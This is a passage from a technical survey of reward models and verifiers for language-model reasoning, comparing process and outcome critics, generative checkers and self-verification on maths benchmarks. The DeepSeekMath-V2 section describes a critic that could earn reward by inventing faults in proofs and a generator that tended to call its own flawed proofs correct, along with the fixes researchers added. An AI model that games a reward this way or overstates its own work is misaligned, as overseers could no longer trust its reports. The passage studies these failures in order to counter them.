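A value model can be trained from final answers alone, without step labels. Yu and colleagues sample complete solutions, label each one 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not, and copy that label to every prefix of the solution. Cobbe and colleagues had used the same method to train the version of their critic that scores every token. Yu and colleagues prove that, with a squared-error loss, the best score for a prefix is the fraction of sampled solutions starting with that prefix that reach the right answer. This fraction estimates the prefix's value.

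No extra completions are necessary, because each sampled solution is already a completion of all its prefixes. But long prefixes rarely recur word for word, so most appear in only one sampled solution, and for those the fraction is 0 or 1. The critic has to learn the value from similar prefixes in other solutions, and the proof does not guarantee how well it does that.

Yu and colleagues argue that a system should use value to decide which partial solution to continue, because a step can be correct without helping to reach the answer. They concede that annotators could judge whether a step is helpful as well as correct, but think this would make labelling even more expensive.

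### From step scores to one solution score

Best-of-N needs one number per candidate, so a system that uses a process reward model has to combine the step scores. For example, if the four steps of a solution get 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.90, the system has to turn those into a single score.

| Rule | Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.31 | Each score is the chance that the step is correct, given that the earlier ones are |
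| Minimum | 0.40 | A solution is as good as its weakest step |
| Last score | 0.90 | The last score already takes the whole solution into account |
| Average | 0.79 | Good steps can make up for a bad one |

If the critic judges correctness, the product of the step scores is the probability that every step is correct, which is why Lightman and colleagues chose it. The product also favours short solutions. Twenty steps with a score of 0.97 each have a product of 0.54, which is lower than the 0.59 for five steps with a score of 0.90 each. Taking the minimum would rank the longer solution higher, but it gives a solution with one doubtful step the same score as one with ten equally doubtful steps.

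For a value model, the last score is the natural choice. On a hard problem, its scores might be 0.10, 0.30, 0.80 and 0.99 as the generator gets past each difficulty. The last score correctly shows that the answer is almost certainly right. Using the product (0.02) or the minimum (0.10) would penalise the solution because the problem looked hard at the start.

The rule for combining step scores has made little difference in practice. Lightman and colleagues solved 78.2% of 500 problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum, a difference of three problems. Lee and colleagues compared the product, the minimum, the average and the last score across many subjects and found only marginal differences, with the minimum slightly ahead. This is probably because the winner among many candidates tends to have high scores at every step, so every rule gives it a high score.

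### Step labels and outcome labels on MATH

The best-known evidence for scoring steps comes from Lightman and colleagues, who trained a process reward model and an outcome reward model from GPT-4. They used each model to choose among up to 1,860 candidate solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. The solutions chosen by the process reward model were correct for 78.2% of the problems. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than majority vote, and it fell further behind the process reward model as the number of candidates grew.

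The result also held on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, which GPT-4 could not have seen in training. Choosing among 100 candidates per question, the process reward model got 72.9% right, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority vote 61.3%. In calculus, chemistry and physics, the outcome reward model did worse than majority vote.

This was not quite a fair test, because the two critics had learned from different solutions. The outcome reward model had about ten times as many, drawn at random, while the process reward model had the ones selected to fool it. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment with models that had used roughly 200 times less computing in their initial training. Human labels for this would have cost too much, so the large process reward model supplied them. Three sets of small critics learned from identical solutions with different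 labels:

- step labels from the large critic, up to the first error;
- one label per solution from the large critic, "correct" only if it accepted every step;
- one label per solution from checking the final answer.

With 500 candidates per problem, step labels gave the best results at every training set size. The large critic's whole-solution labels came next, ahead of checking the final answer, presumably because they did not reward right answers from wrong reasoning. The whole-solution labels make the experiment convincing because they came from the same source as the step labels, so the source can't explain why the step labels did better.

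Uesato and colleagues found almost no difference between process and outcome reward models on GSM8K. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to the amount of data, since in their results a few step labels do about as well as many outcome labels. Peiyi Wang and colleagues think the dataset matters too, because GSM8K problems take fewer steps than MATH problems. Wang's results fit that explanation. On GSM8K, the process reward model beat the outcome reward model by only 0.7 to 1.4 points. On MATH500, with 256 candidates, the accuracies were as follows:

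| Generator | Majority vote | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 39.4% | 40.4% | 44.5% |
| LLemma-34B | 44.2% | 43.7% | 46.0% |
| DeepSeek-67B | 45.4% | 45.3% | 47.0% |

The critic's advantage over majority vote disappeared when the generator improved and the critic stayed the same. After Peiyi Wang and colleagues trained a 7B generator further by reinforcement learning, majority vote scored 42.3% on MATH500 and the process reward model scored 41.1%.

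All these accuracies are low by current standards. They are still useful for comparing labels, but they provide little evidence of how much a process reward model would help a generator that already solves nearly every problem in the set.

### The comparison across many subjects

Outside mathematics the case for step scores is weaker. As the previous section mentioned, Lee and colleagues found that process reward models beat outcome reward models in mathematics but not across the subjects of MMLU-Pro. They had trained both kinds of critic from the same language models on the same questions, and tested them on candidates from five generators. (They also tested critics that write an assessment first, which the next section covers.)

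They offer two explanations. One is that a process reward model has more chances to make a mistake on a long solution. If it wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, it will reject at least one step in 18% of flawless ten-step solutions and in 64% of flawless fifty-step ones. Lee and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain assumptions about the errors at each step, the expected squared error in the logarithm of the solution's score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. An outcome reward model's error has a bound that doesn't depend on length.

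Training usually treats every step after the first error as wrong or leaves those steps out, so a critic never learns that a later step can repair an earlier one. In ProcessBench, process reward models did especially badly on solutions that recover from a mistake, and the 7B critics did worse than the 1.5B ones. Larger models may learn the flawed assumption that errors can't be repaired more thoroughly than smaller ones do.

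The direct evidence on length is mixed. As solutions got longer, the process reward model fell behind the outcome reward model at judging whether a single solution was right. But across subjects, the correlation between average solution length and the gain over majority vote was near zero (−0.058) for the process reward model and 0.316 for the outcome reward model.

The other explanation is bad labels. No one has hired lawyers and doctors to label hundreds of thousands of reasoning steps, so a language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, labeled the steps for MMLU-Pro. To test how much labeling errors could matter, Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the human labels in PRM800K. The process reward model's accuracy was highly sensitive to these errors.

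I find it hard to distinguish between the two explanations using the MMLU-Pro results alone, because a program can check multiple-choice answers exactly, but the step labels contain an unknown number of mistakes.

 The comparison shows that exact outcome labels can match machine-made step labels. It leaves open how well step labels from experts would do.

Lee and colleagues recommend process reward models when solutions are short and have clean labels, and outcome reward models when solutions are long, often recover from errors, or have noisy labels. Both kinds of model take the same time to run.

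Other studies disagree about how well step critics trained on mathematics work in other subjects. *VersaPRM*, whose training data Lee and colleagues reused, reports that existing process reward models perform poorly outside mathematics and that training on many subjects helps. *ContextPRM* also finds limited generalisation, and trains its critic on whether each step follows coherently from the previous ones instead of on subject knowledge. But *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that critics trained on mathematics did about as well on programming tasks as critics trained for code. This may be because programming is closer to mathematics than law is.

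### Scores with a reliability estimate

A score of 0.75 looks the same whether the critic has good grounds for it or is close to guessing. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, built a value model called BetaPRM that also estimates how far to trust each score. For each prefix it outputs a mean μ, which is the usual score, and a concentration κ, which is high when the critic is confident. Together they define a beta distribution, a bell-like or flat curve over the possible values between 0 and 1, with standard deviation

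σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1)).

With μ = 0.8, a concentration of 3 gives a standard deviation of 0.20, and a concentration of 63 gives 0.05.

For each prefix, the training data record how many of 16 completions succeeded. An ordinary value model learns to output the fraction that succeeded, while BetaPRM learns to give a high probability to the observed count. Suppose μ is 0.5. A critic with very high κ gives a probability of about 20% to eight successes and only 0.2% to two. A critic with κ = 2 gives every count from 0 to 16 the same probability, about 6%. A confident critic therefore does better in training when the count is near eight and much worse when it is not, so the critic does best by being confident only where it can predict the count well. An extra penalty discourages high κ when μ is far from the observed fraction.

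Li and colleagues tested it on mathematics problems with images, choosing among 16 candidates. Their selection rule takes the average score and subtracts a penalty for each step with a high σ. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was 1.3 to 3.4 points higher than with an ordinary process reward model, depending on the language model behind the critic. The two methods differ in both training and selection rule, so the comparison doesn't show how much the reliability estimate contributes by itself.

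The estimate can also reduce computation. The system samples a few candidates and stops if the top candidate's score minus a margin for uncertainty is higher than every other candidate's score plus a corresponding margin. Otherwise, it generates new endings from a doubtful step in another strong candidate. This method used up to 33.57% fewer tokens than always sampling 16 candidates and was more accurate.

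### Training without labels

Gadetsky and colleagues' critic, uPRM, learns to judge correctness without human labels on the steps or checks of the final answers. Its training signal comes from an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The researchers write a plus or minus sign after each step of a solution and read the probability the language model assigns to each sign.

For cookie solution B, suppose the language model gives a plus sign probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20 after the three steps. The plausibility of each position for the first error is then:

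| First error | Calculation | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Step 2 | 0.95 × 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Step 3 | 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 | 0.68 |
| None | 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.20 | 0.17 |

The most plausible error position is step 3, the faulty division. Language models judge more reliably when they see several cases together, so Gadetsky and colleagues put a batch of marked solutions into one text, where the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones. They then use reinforcement learning to train the critic to choose error positions that make the whole batch plausible. A batch can look very plausible just because every solution has its error marked at the same position, so the researchers added a correction for this. The trained critic scores one solution at a time, like any other process reward model.

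uPRM was up to 15 percentage points more accurate at locating the first error than the same language model judging solutions one by one. It beat majority vote by up to 6.9 points with 256 candidates from a small Llama model. When choosing among eight candidates, it did about as well as critics trained on human step labels.

uPRM's training used no labels, but human labels did influence which solutions it learned from. Those solutions came from PRM800K, and Lightman and colleagues had selected most of them by checking final answers and using a critic trained on human labels. This selection gave uPRM an unusually instructive set of mistakes. It is unclear how well the method works on solutions that nobody has selected, which matters for subjects in which no such collection exists.

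## Critics that write an assessment before giving a score

A generative critic checks the solution in writing and then gives a score. The critics in the previous two sections produce a score as soon as they have read the solution, so they cannot redo a calculation first. Chain-of-thought reasoning helps a generator solve problems, and a generative critic uses the same technique to judge solutions.

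### From a written check to a number

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained an ordinary language model to do this. It reads the question x and a solution y, writes a check v, and comes to the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The score is the probability that the model then gives to the token "Yes". Since the check is a random sample, another one might reach a different verdict. The critic therefore writes K checks and the system averages the results:

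score(x, y) = (1/K) Σᵢ P("Yes" | x, y, vᵢ)

Zhang and colleagues normally used K = 32. The table shows hypothetical values for two of the cookie solutions, with K = 3.

| Solution | Check 1 | Check 2 | Check 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (96 ÷ 16 = 6) | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| B (96 ÷ 4 = 24) | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.33 |

Suppose the critic writes in its first two checks of solution B that the last step should divide by the number of people, but in the third confirms only that 96 ÷ 4 is 24. With the third check alone, B would have beaten A by 0.93 to 0.92, but averaging the scores from all the checks puts A far ahead.

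The critic has usually reached a verdict by the time it gets to the final question, so most of these probabilities should be close to 0 or 1. The score is then roughly the share of checks that end in "Yes". Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) found in *When To Solve, When To Verify* that counting the "Yes" verdicts also works well. Averaging helps with mistakes that vary from one check to the next, but it can't help if the critic misreads the question every time.

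### Training a critic to write checks

To train such a critic, developers need examples of good checks. Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model, write them for solutions to GSM8K problems. They also gave Gemini another solution that had reached the right answer, which made errors easier to spot. They kept a check only if its verdict agreed with the reference answer. That filter is weak by itself, because a random verdict has an even chance of passing. They then trained Gemma models with 2B to 9B parameters to write these checks, and added correct solutions to the training data for the models to imitate. Adding a moderate number of solutions improved the critic, but adding too many made it worse.

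Choosing among 16 solutions with the 9B critic raised accuracy on GSM8K from 73% to 93.4%. Choosing among 32 solutions raised accuracy on MATH500 from 28% to 44.6%, although the critic had trained only on grade-school problems. The critic's advantage over a direct scorer, which gives a number without writing anything, grew with difficulty, from 0.5 percentage points on MMLU's elementary mathematics questions to 3.5 points on its abstract algebra questions. Writing the assessment seems to account for most of this advantage, since a version that answered "Yes" or "No" without writing a check was at best slightly better than a direct scorer.

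One GSM8K problem shows the kind of error a written check can catch. Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 a month each, with 20% off for taking both. The solution treats $10 as the price of both services together, so it takes 20% off $10 instead of $20. The direct scorer gave this solution 0.999. The generative critic identified the faulty step in its check, calculated the correct price of $16, and gave the solution 0.0015.

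The researchers picked that example, and the critic was not always so decisive. In a MATH problem about the equation of a line, the solution contained a small error in simplifying an expression. The direct scorer gave it 0.827 and the generative critic gave it 0.438, probably because some of the critic's checks found the solution correct and others did not.

### Checks for each reasoning step

A generative critic can also check each reasoning step separately. In *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, AAAI-26, 2026), the critic writes an analysis and a short Python program for each step. The system runs the program and adds its output to the text, and the critic then answers "Yes" or "No". The step's score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over several checks as before.

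Zhao and colleagues label steps using sampled completions, but their rule is stricter than the one for the hard labels in the previous section, which accept a step if even one completion succeeds. They divide the success rate after the step by the success rate before it, and accept the step only if the ratio is at least 0.8. If 60% of completions succeed before a step and 30% after it, the ratio is 0.5 and the step counts as wrong. The reasoning model QwQ-32B then wrote the example checks and judged the steps itself. The researchers discarded every solution where its judgments disagreed with the labels, about 51% of the total, leaving 23,000 training examples.

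The critics were tested on ProcessBench, a collection of solutions in which people have marked the wrong steps. The F1 score in the table is high only if a critic both finds the first error in faulty solutions and accepts correct ones.

| Critic | Training examples | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, "Yes" or "No" without a check | 23,000 | 60.0 |
| GenPRM 7B, one check per step | 23,000 | 75.2 |
| GenPRM 7B, eight checks per step | 23,000 | 80.5 |
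| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, direct scorer | about 344,000 | 78.3 |
| QwQ-32B, no training as a critic | none | 83.7 |

With eight checks, a 7B critic outperformed a direct scorer ten times its size trained on about 15 times as many examples. Most of the gain came from written reasoning rather than code. A critic that trained and checked with written reasoning alone reached 78.8, and one that used code alone reached 69.6. But QwQ-32B, which wrote the training checks, scored higher than any of the GenPRM critics, including one of its own size (82.6). The small number of training examples is less surprising given that a strong reasoning model produced them.

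Extra checks helped most on hard problems. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) give separate results for each source of problems. For a 1.5B critic, going from one check to eight raised F1 from 55.1 to 65.3 on olympiad problems but lowered it from 52.8 to 51.3 on GSM8K.

*Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) describes ThinkPRM, a critic that needed even less data. Its training set was 1,000 synthetic checks with about 8,000 step labels, 1% of the number in PRM800K. Because ThinkPRM builds on reasoning models that already write long chains of thought, developers can also use more compute by forcing the critic to continue a single check for longer, instead of sampling more checks.

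Checking every step has looked less promising outside mathematics. Lee and colleagues compared critics across many subjects, and generative critics that judged whole solutions gave the most consistent gains of any they tested. Generative critics that judged each step were not competitive. Lee and colleagues attribute this to noisy step labels and long solutions, the same explanation they give for direct scorers.

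### What checking costs

Every check uses tokens that could have been used to generate more candidates. On MATH, Zhang and colleagues' critic needed only about five solutions to match the direct scorer's result with 32. At 32 checks per solution, however, those five solutions require 160 checks. If a check is about as long as a solution, the critic's method requires generating about 165 texts, compared with 32 for the direct scorer.

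Singhi and colleagues measured this trade-off against majority vote, which spends its whole budget on solutions. They express the cost of S solutions with V checks each as

C = S(1 + λV),

where λ is the length of a check divided by the length of a solution. Their trained critics wrote checks up to twice as long as the solutions, so λ was 2. With 32 checks each, 16 solutions cost as much as 1,040 solutions without checks.

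In each experiment, the same language model wrote both the solutions and the checks. The table shows how much compute the critic needed to match majority vote and to reach the larger gain in the last column.

| Model and problems | To match the vote | For the gain | Gain over the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | almost double |
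| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

The critics in the first three rows had special training, and the other two rows show results from the model without it. AIME is a competition for strong high-school students. Some of these gains amount to very few problems. The MATH set had 128 problems, so 1.7% is about two of them.

Majority vote is the better choice on a small budget, but its accuracy levels off at around 128 solutions. Beyond that, a critic can make better use of extra compute, especially on hard problems, where the right answer may be too rare to win a vote. Using the critic solved up to 30% more of the hardest MATH problems than voting did. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern with GenPRM on a set of competition problems, where more checking overtook voting as the token budget grew.

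With Llama-3.1-8B, the trained critic needed up to 16 times less compute than the untrained one to reach the same accuracy. A developer also has to decide how to split compute between generating solutions and checking them, since too few solutions may not include a right one and too few checks may fail to identify it. Singhi and colleagues found that the best number of solutions grows as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39, where C is the compute budget. With 100 times the compute, the best split would have about 14 times as many solutions and about six times as many checks of each one.

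### A critic for mathematical proofs

Proofs often have no final answer to compare, so majority vote is not an option. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek built a generative critic for proofs. It reads a proof, lists any faults it finds, and grades the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or missing details, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw.

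Human experts graded a set of proofs, and the critic learned to match their grades by reinforcement learning. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the critic's grade and s is the expert's. Because the reward depends only on the grades, the critic can get the full reward for grading a flawed proof correctly even if the faults it describes don't exist.

To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on assessments that experts had rated. It reads the problem, the proof and the critic's assessment, and judges whether the faults the critic reports are real and whether they justify the grade. The researchers then multiplied the critic's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so that inventing faults lowered the reward.

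The average rating of the critic's assessments rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The meta-verifier supplied both these ratings and the reward, so part of the rise may come from the critic learning what the meta-verifier rates highly. The accuracy of the grades stayed the same, so a grade can evidently be right even when the faults listed with it are wrong.

The generator had a related problem. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the critic could easily find flaws. They trained it to grade itself honestly with the reward

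R = 0.76 s + 0.24 (1 − |s′ − s|) m,

where s is now the critic's grade for the proof, s′ is the generator's own grade and m is the meta-verifier's rating of the self-assessment. (A response in the wrong format gets nothing.) Suppose the proof has a fatal flaw, so s = 0. If the generator claims a perfect proof, it gets 0. If it admits the flaw and describes it accurately, it gets 0.24. A sound proof with an accurate self-assessment gets 1, so finding and fixing a flaw pays much better than confessing to it.

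As the generator improved, experts found its errors harder to spot, so the researchers automated the labelling. The critic assessed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier reviewed every assessment that reported a fault. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the assessments with the lowest grade, the proof got that grade. If it confirmed no reported fault, the proof got 1. The researchers sent the remaining proofs to experts or left them out. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

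For the hardest problems, a single model wrote, checked and revised the proofs. It began with 64 proofs and wrote 64 checks of each, or 4,096 checks before any revision. In each round, the system took the 64 proofs with the highest average grades and paired each with eight of its checks, favouring checks that reported faults. The model then wrote a revised proof for every pair. The search stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds.

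Experts graded the top-ranked proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks. On the others, the model usually found real faults in its own proof, so the checks also helped identify flawed proofs. The results also depend on repeated revision and a lot of compute, so they don't show how much the critic contributed.

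### What the ranking leaves out

A system that ranks candidates by score uses only the average, however detailed the checks are. Suppose two proofs each get 64 checks. For the first, 32 checks give a grade of 1 and 32 give 0.5 because of a missing detail. For the second, 48 checks give 1 and 16 report a fatal flaw and give 0. Both proofs average 0.75, so they rank equally. DeepSeek's labelling process, by contrast, would give the second proof 0 if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the 16 reports.

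The ranking also does not reflect mistakes in the checks. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a solution adds up the hours of a project correctly but then divides 90 minutes by 7.5 hours. The printed check rightly rejects the division, but it also rejects the correct addition for not converting the minutes to hours, which the solution had done. The verdict is "No" either way, and the false objection has no visible effect on the score. It would matter if a person or a model used the check to repair the solution.

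Zhao and colleagues tested whether written analyses of wrong steps help a generator revise its solution. Over three rounds of revision with GenPRM's analyses, average accuracy across two generators and four sets of mathematics problems rose from 45.7% to 51.5%. When the generators criticised their own work instead, average accuracy reached only 46.1%.

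## Scores a model gives to its own answers

Training a critic requires labelled solutions and often a second model. In self-verification, the generator scores its own answers, usually with only a suitable prompt. However, a model that makes a mistake while solving a problem may repeat it while checking the answer.

### Working backwards from the answer

Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, had the model treat its answer as a known fact and work backwards to a number given in the question. The model should recover that number if its answer is right, and usually gets a different one if it is wrong.

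The cookie problem contains three numbers: 4 batches, 2 dozen cookies in each batch, and 16 people.

1. The generator writes five solutions. Suppose their answers are 6, 6, 24, 24 and 8, so a majority vote would end in a tie.
2. The model turns each answer into a statement, such as "Each person eats 6 cookies."
3. A program adds the statement to the question and replaces one of the numbers with X. The model works out X ten times. The program then does the same with each of the other numbers.
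4. The program counts how often X came out equal to the hidden number, and returns the answer with the most matches.

If the program hides the 16 and adds that each person eats 6 cookies, the model should calculate 96 ÷ 6 = 16, which matches the hidden number. If the program instead adds that each person eats 24 cookies, the model should calculate 96 ÷ 24 = 4, which does not match. The model will sometimes make mistakes, so the hypothetical counts in the table are not all 10 or 0.

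| Statement | 4 hidden | 2 hidden | 16 hidden | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person eats 6 cookies | 9 | 8 | 10 | 27 |
| Each person eats 24 cookies | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Each person eats 8 cookies | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The ten repetitions are there to prevent ties. With one attempt per number, the score could only be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and several answers would often share the top score.

The program hides each number in turn because some numbers do not affect the answer. In one of the paper's examples, Dana works 9 hours on Friday, 10 on Saturday and 3 on Sunday at $13 an hour, and the question is how much she earned at the weekend. Nobody can work out the 9 from her weekend earnings, so a check that hid only that number would fail the right answer as well as wrong ones. When the program hides each of the four numbers in turn, the Friday hours add almost nothing to any answer's score, and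 the other three numbers still distinguish the right answer from wrong ones.

Questions about common sense or dates may have no suitable number to hide. For these, Weng and colleagues add the restated answer to the facts in the question and ask the model whether the result is correct, true or false. The score is the number of times in ten that it answers "True". The two variants are

hidden numbers: score(y) = Σₚ Σᵣ 1(attempt p recovers number r)

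true or false: score(y) = Σₚ 1(attempt p ends in "True")

where each term is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it does not. Weng's revision of October 2023, which carries a note of acceptance at the EMNLP conference, prints these two lines with their labels exchanged. The paper's own explanation and worked example leave no doubt about which is which.

On arithmetic problems, hiding numbers generally worked better than asking "true or false". The researchers think a hidden number gives the model a specific unknown to solve for, while a true-or-false question lets it ignore facts it should use.

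### What the backward check added

OpenAI's code-davinci-002, the stronger of the two main models in the experiments, improved its accuracy on GSM8K from 60.8% with a single solution to 65.1% with self-verification. It also improved on the other seven datasets, by between 0.4 and 3.6 percentage points. The older code-davinci-001 gained less than one point on seven of the eight datasets.

A single solution is a weak baseline for a method that generates five solutions and then dozens of checks. Majority vote reached 78.0% on GSM8K with the same model, 13 points more than self-verification, though the vote may have used more than five candidates. When Weng and colleagues used self-verification to choose between the two most popular answers from the vote, accuracy rose only to 78.3%, or about four more problems out of 1,300. Across all eight datasets, the average gain over the vote was 0.2 points.

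A second analysis covers only problems where the candidates included one correct answer and at least one wrong one, since the choice matters only for these. GSM8K had 601 such problems, with an average of 2.8 different answers each.

| Dataset | Problems | Random choice | Greedy decoding | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 601 | 35.7% | 53.4% | 58.9% |
| SVAMP | 274 | 39.4% | 51.5% | 58.4% |
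| AQUA-RAT | 123 | 36.9% | 50.3% | 51.2% |
| AddSub | 77 | 46.9% | 56.7% | 74.0% |
| MultiArith | 73 | 45.6% | 71.2% | 89.0% |
| SingleEq | 51 | 43.3% | 51.0% | 74.5% |

Self-verification beats a random choice on every dataset, so the scores carry some information. They are most useful on the easy datasets at the bottom of the table, which contain one-step or two-step sums. On GSM8K, the method still chose a wrong answer on about 40% of the problems. The table does not compare self-verification with a vote among the same candidates, which would be the natural alternative.

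Weng and colleagues tested self-verification on models from 0.4B to 175B parameters. It did not help small models, and the ability to check became reliable only as size increased. This makes sense because recovering a hidden number is itself a word problem, and a model that can't solve the original will often fail at the reversed version too.

The researchers also say that the method checks conclusions and is not suitable for judging the reasoning that led to them. The backward check doesn't use the written solution. A solution that reaches 6 by wrongly dividing the 24 cookies in one batch by the four batches gets the same 27 points as a sound one. Likewise, a score of 2 for the answer 24 doesn't show that the mistake was in the third step.

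### The probability of "True"

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, asked the model whether its own answer was true. Their prompt gives the question, the proposed answer and two options, (A) True and (B) False. The score, which they call P(True), is the probability the model assigns to option A. This takes much less computation than the backward check because the model generates no text and the program reads only one probability.

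P(True) differs from the probability of the solution's text, which earlier sections showed to be a poor guide. A correct answer in unusual wording may be improbable as text and still get a high P(True). The trained critics in the previous section that answer "Yes" or "No" produce their scores the same way, but they first write out a check of the solution.

The Anthropic researchers tested models with 0.8B to 52B parameters on trivia, arithmetic, GSM8K, short programs and a task in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were correct much more often than answers overall, and the difference grew with model size. But without examples in the prompt, most scores were close to 0.5 and they were poorly calibrated, meaning they did not match the actual share of correct answers.

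Putting 20 solved examples in the prompt made the scores much better calibrated, but improved their separation of right answers from wrong ones less. This barely helps best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores, but it would help when selecting answers by a score cutoff or a random draw weighted by score.

Models trained further with human feedback tend to be overconfident. Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected this on several multiple-choice tests by raising the temperature to 2.5. With two options, a probability of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. At a temperature of 2.5, the odds become 99^(1/2.5), or about 6.3 to 1, which is a probability of 0.86. The correction keeps the candidates in the same order, so it doesn't change which one best-of-N selects.

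Showing the model several of its own samples before asking about one of them improved its judgment. In the paper's example, the model is asked who the third president of the United States was and is given five brainstormed answers, two of which are Thomas Jefferson. It then has to say whether James Monroe is correct. This resembles a majority vote in which the model itself can detect disagreement among the samples. The improvement was large for short answers and smaller for code and GSM8K, where samples are long and agreement is harder to detect.

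A related score, P(IK), estimates whether the model can answer a question correctly. The model computes it from the question alone, so every candidate answer would get the same score and P(IK) can't rank them. A system could use it to choose which questions to refuse. P(IK) also requires training and transfers imperfectly to other kinds of question. After training on trivia, a 52B model scored a question it could answer above one it could not in about 86% of trivia pairs, but in only 62% of GSM8K pairs (chance is 50%). Adding three other kinds of task to the training raised the GSM8K figure to 75%.

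### Ratings in words

A model can also write its rating as a number from 1 to 10, or as a word. In 2023 Yao and colleagues used both kinds in Tree of Thoughts, a method that searches through partial solutions. One of their tasks was Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. After each step, the model writes a word such as "sure" or "impossible" to rate whether the remaining numbers can still make 24.

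Suppose the four numbers are 2, 5, 8 and 9. The table shows three hypothetical ratings for each of three partial solutions. "Sure" counts as 1, "likely" as 0.5 and "impossible" as 0.

| Steps so far | Numbers left | Ratings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 − 5 = 4, 8 − 2 = 6 | 4, 6 | sure, sure, sure | 1.00 |
| 9 − 5 = 4 | 2, 4, 8 | likely, sure, likely | 0.67 |
| 9 − 8 = 1, 5 − 2 = 3 | 1, 3 | impossible, impossible, impossible | 0.00 |

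The first is easy to judge because 4 × 6 is 24, and the last is easy because 1 and 3 can't make anything larger than 4. The middle one can also reach 24, as (8 − 2) × 4, but the model has to find that combination to confirm this.

These ratings estimate the value of a prefix, as a value model does, but without training. They are coarse, and the developer must assign a number to each word. Counting "likely" as 0.1 instead of 0.5 would lower the middle score in the table from 0.67 to 0.40 without changing the order. A search that samples partial solutions according to their scores would then continue from the middle one less often. The stochastic beam search of Xie and colleagues, described in a later section, also uses the generator's own scores for each step.

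### Repeating the same mistake

All these methods use the same model to write and score an answer. The model can catch a careless multiplication error when it rechecks its work, because it is unlikely to make the same error twice, but it is more likely to repeat a misreading of the question.

The previous section described a problem in which Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 a month each, with 20% off for taking both. A model that takes $10 as the price of the pair will answer $8 instead of $16. If it checks that answer by hiding the 20% and working backwards, and misreads the price again, it will look for the discount that turns $10 into $8 and find 20%, which matches the hidden number. Ten checks with the same misreading would give the wrong answer ten points and the correct answer none, because no discount turns $10 into $16.

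Kadavath and colleagues found some evidence that models have particular trouble judging their own answers. Models of every size were better at telling right from wrong answers in samples written by smaller models. The researchers suggest that a model's own samples lie near the limit of what it can judge, or that it is overconfident about them. The first explanation is consistent with stronger models making subtler mistakes, which any evaluator would find harder to spot.

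*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known case against self-checking. In its experiments, a model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and then answered again using the review. Earlier experiments had reported large gains from this procedure, but they used the known correct answers to stop the model from revising answers that were already right. Accuracy fell when the model revised its answers without this help.

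| Model | Test | First answer | After one review | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

The size of the drop depended on the model and the wording of the request. With a prompt that asked only whether the answer was correct and why, GPT-4-Turbo fell from 91.5% to 91.0% on GSM8K, a difference of one question out of 200. GPT-3.5's sharp drop on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, was probably due more to the prompt's influence than to poor judgment. The test's wrong options are plausible, and a request to look for problems may be enough to push the model towards one of them.

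Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) reached a similar view in *CRITIC*, which tested a method that lets a model check its answer with a search engine or by running code, and then rewrite it. On factual questions, most of the benefit came from the tools. When the models used only their own critiques, the average F1 score, which measures overlap with the reference answer, fell by 0.03 points for one OpenAI model and rose by 2.33 for another. With the search engine, the scores rose by 5.6 and 7.7 points respectively.

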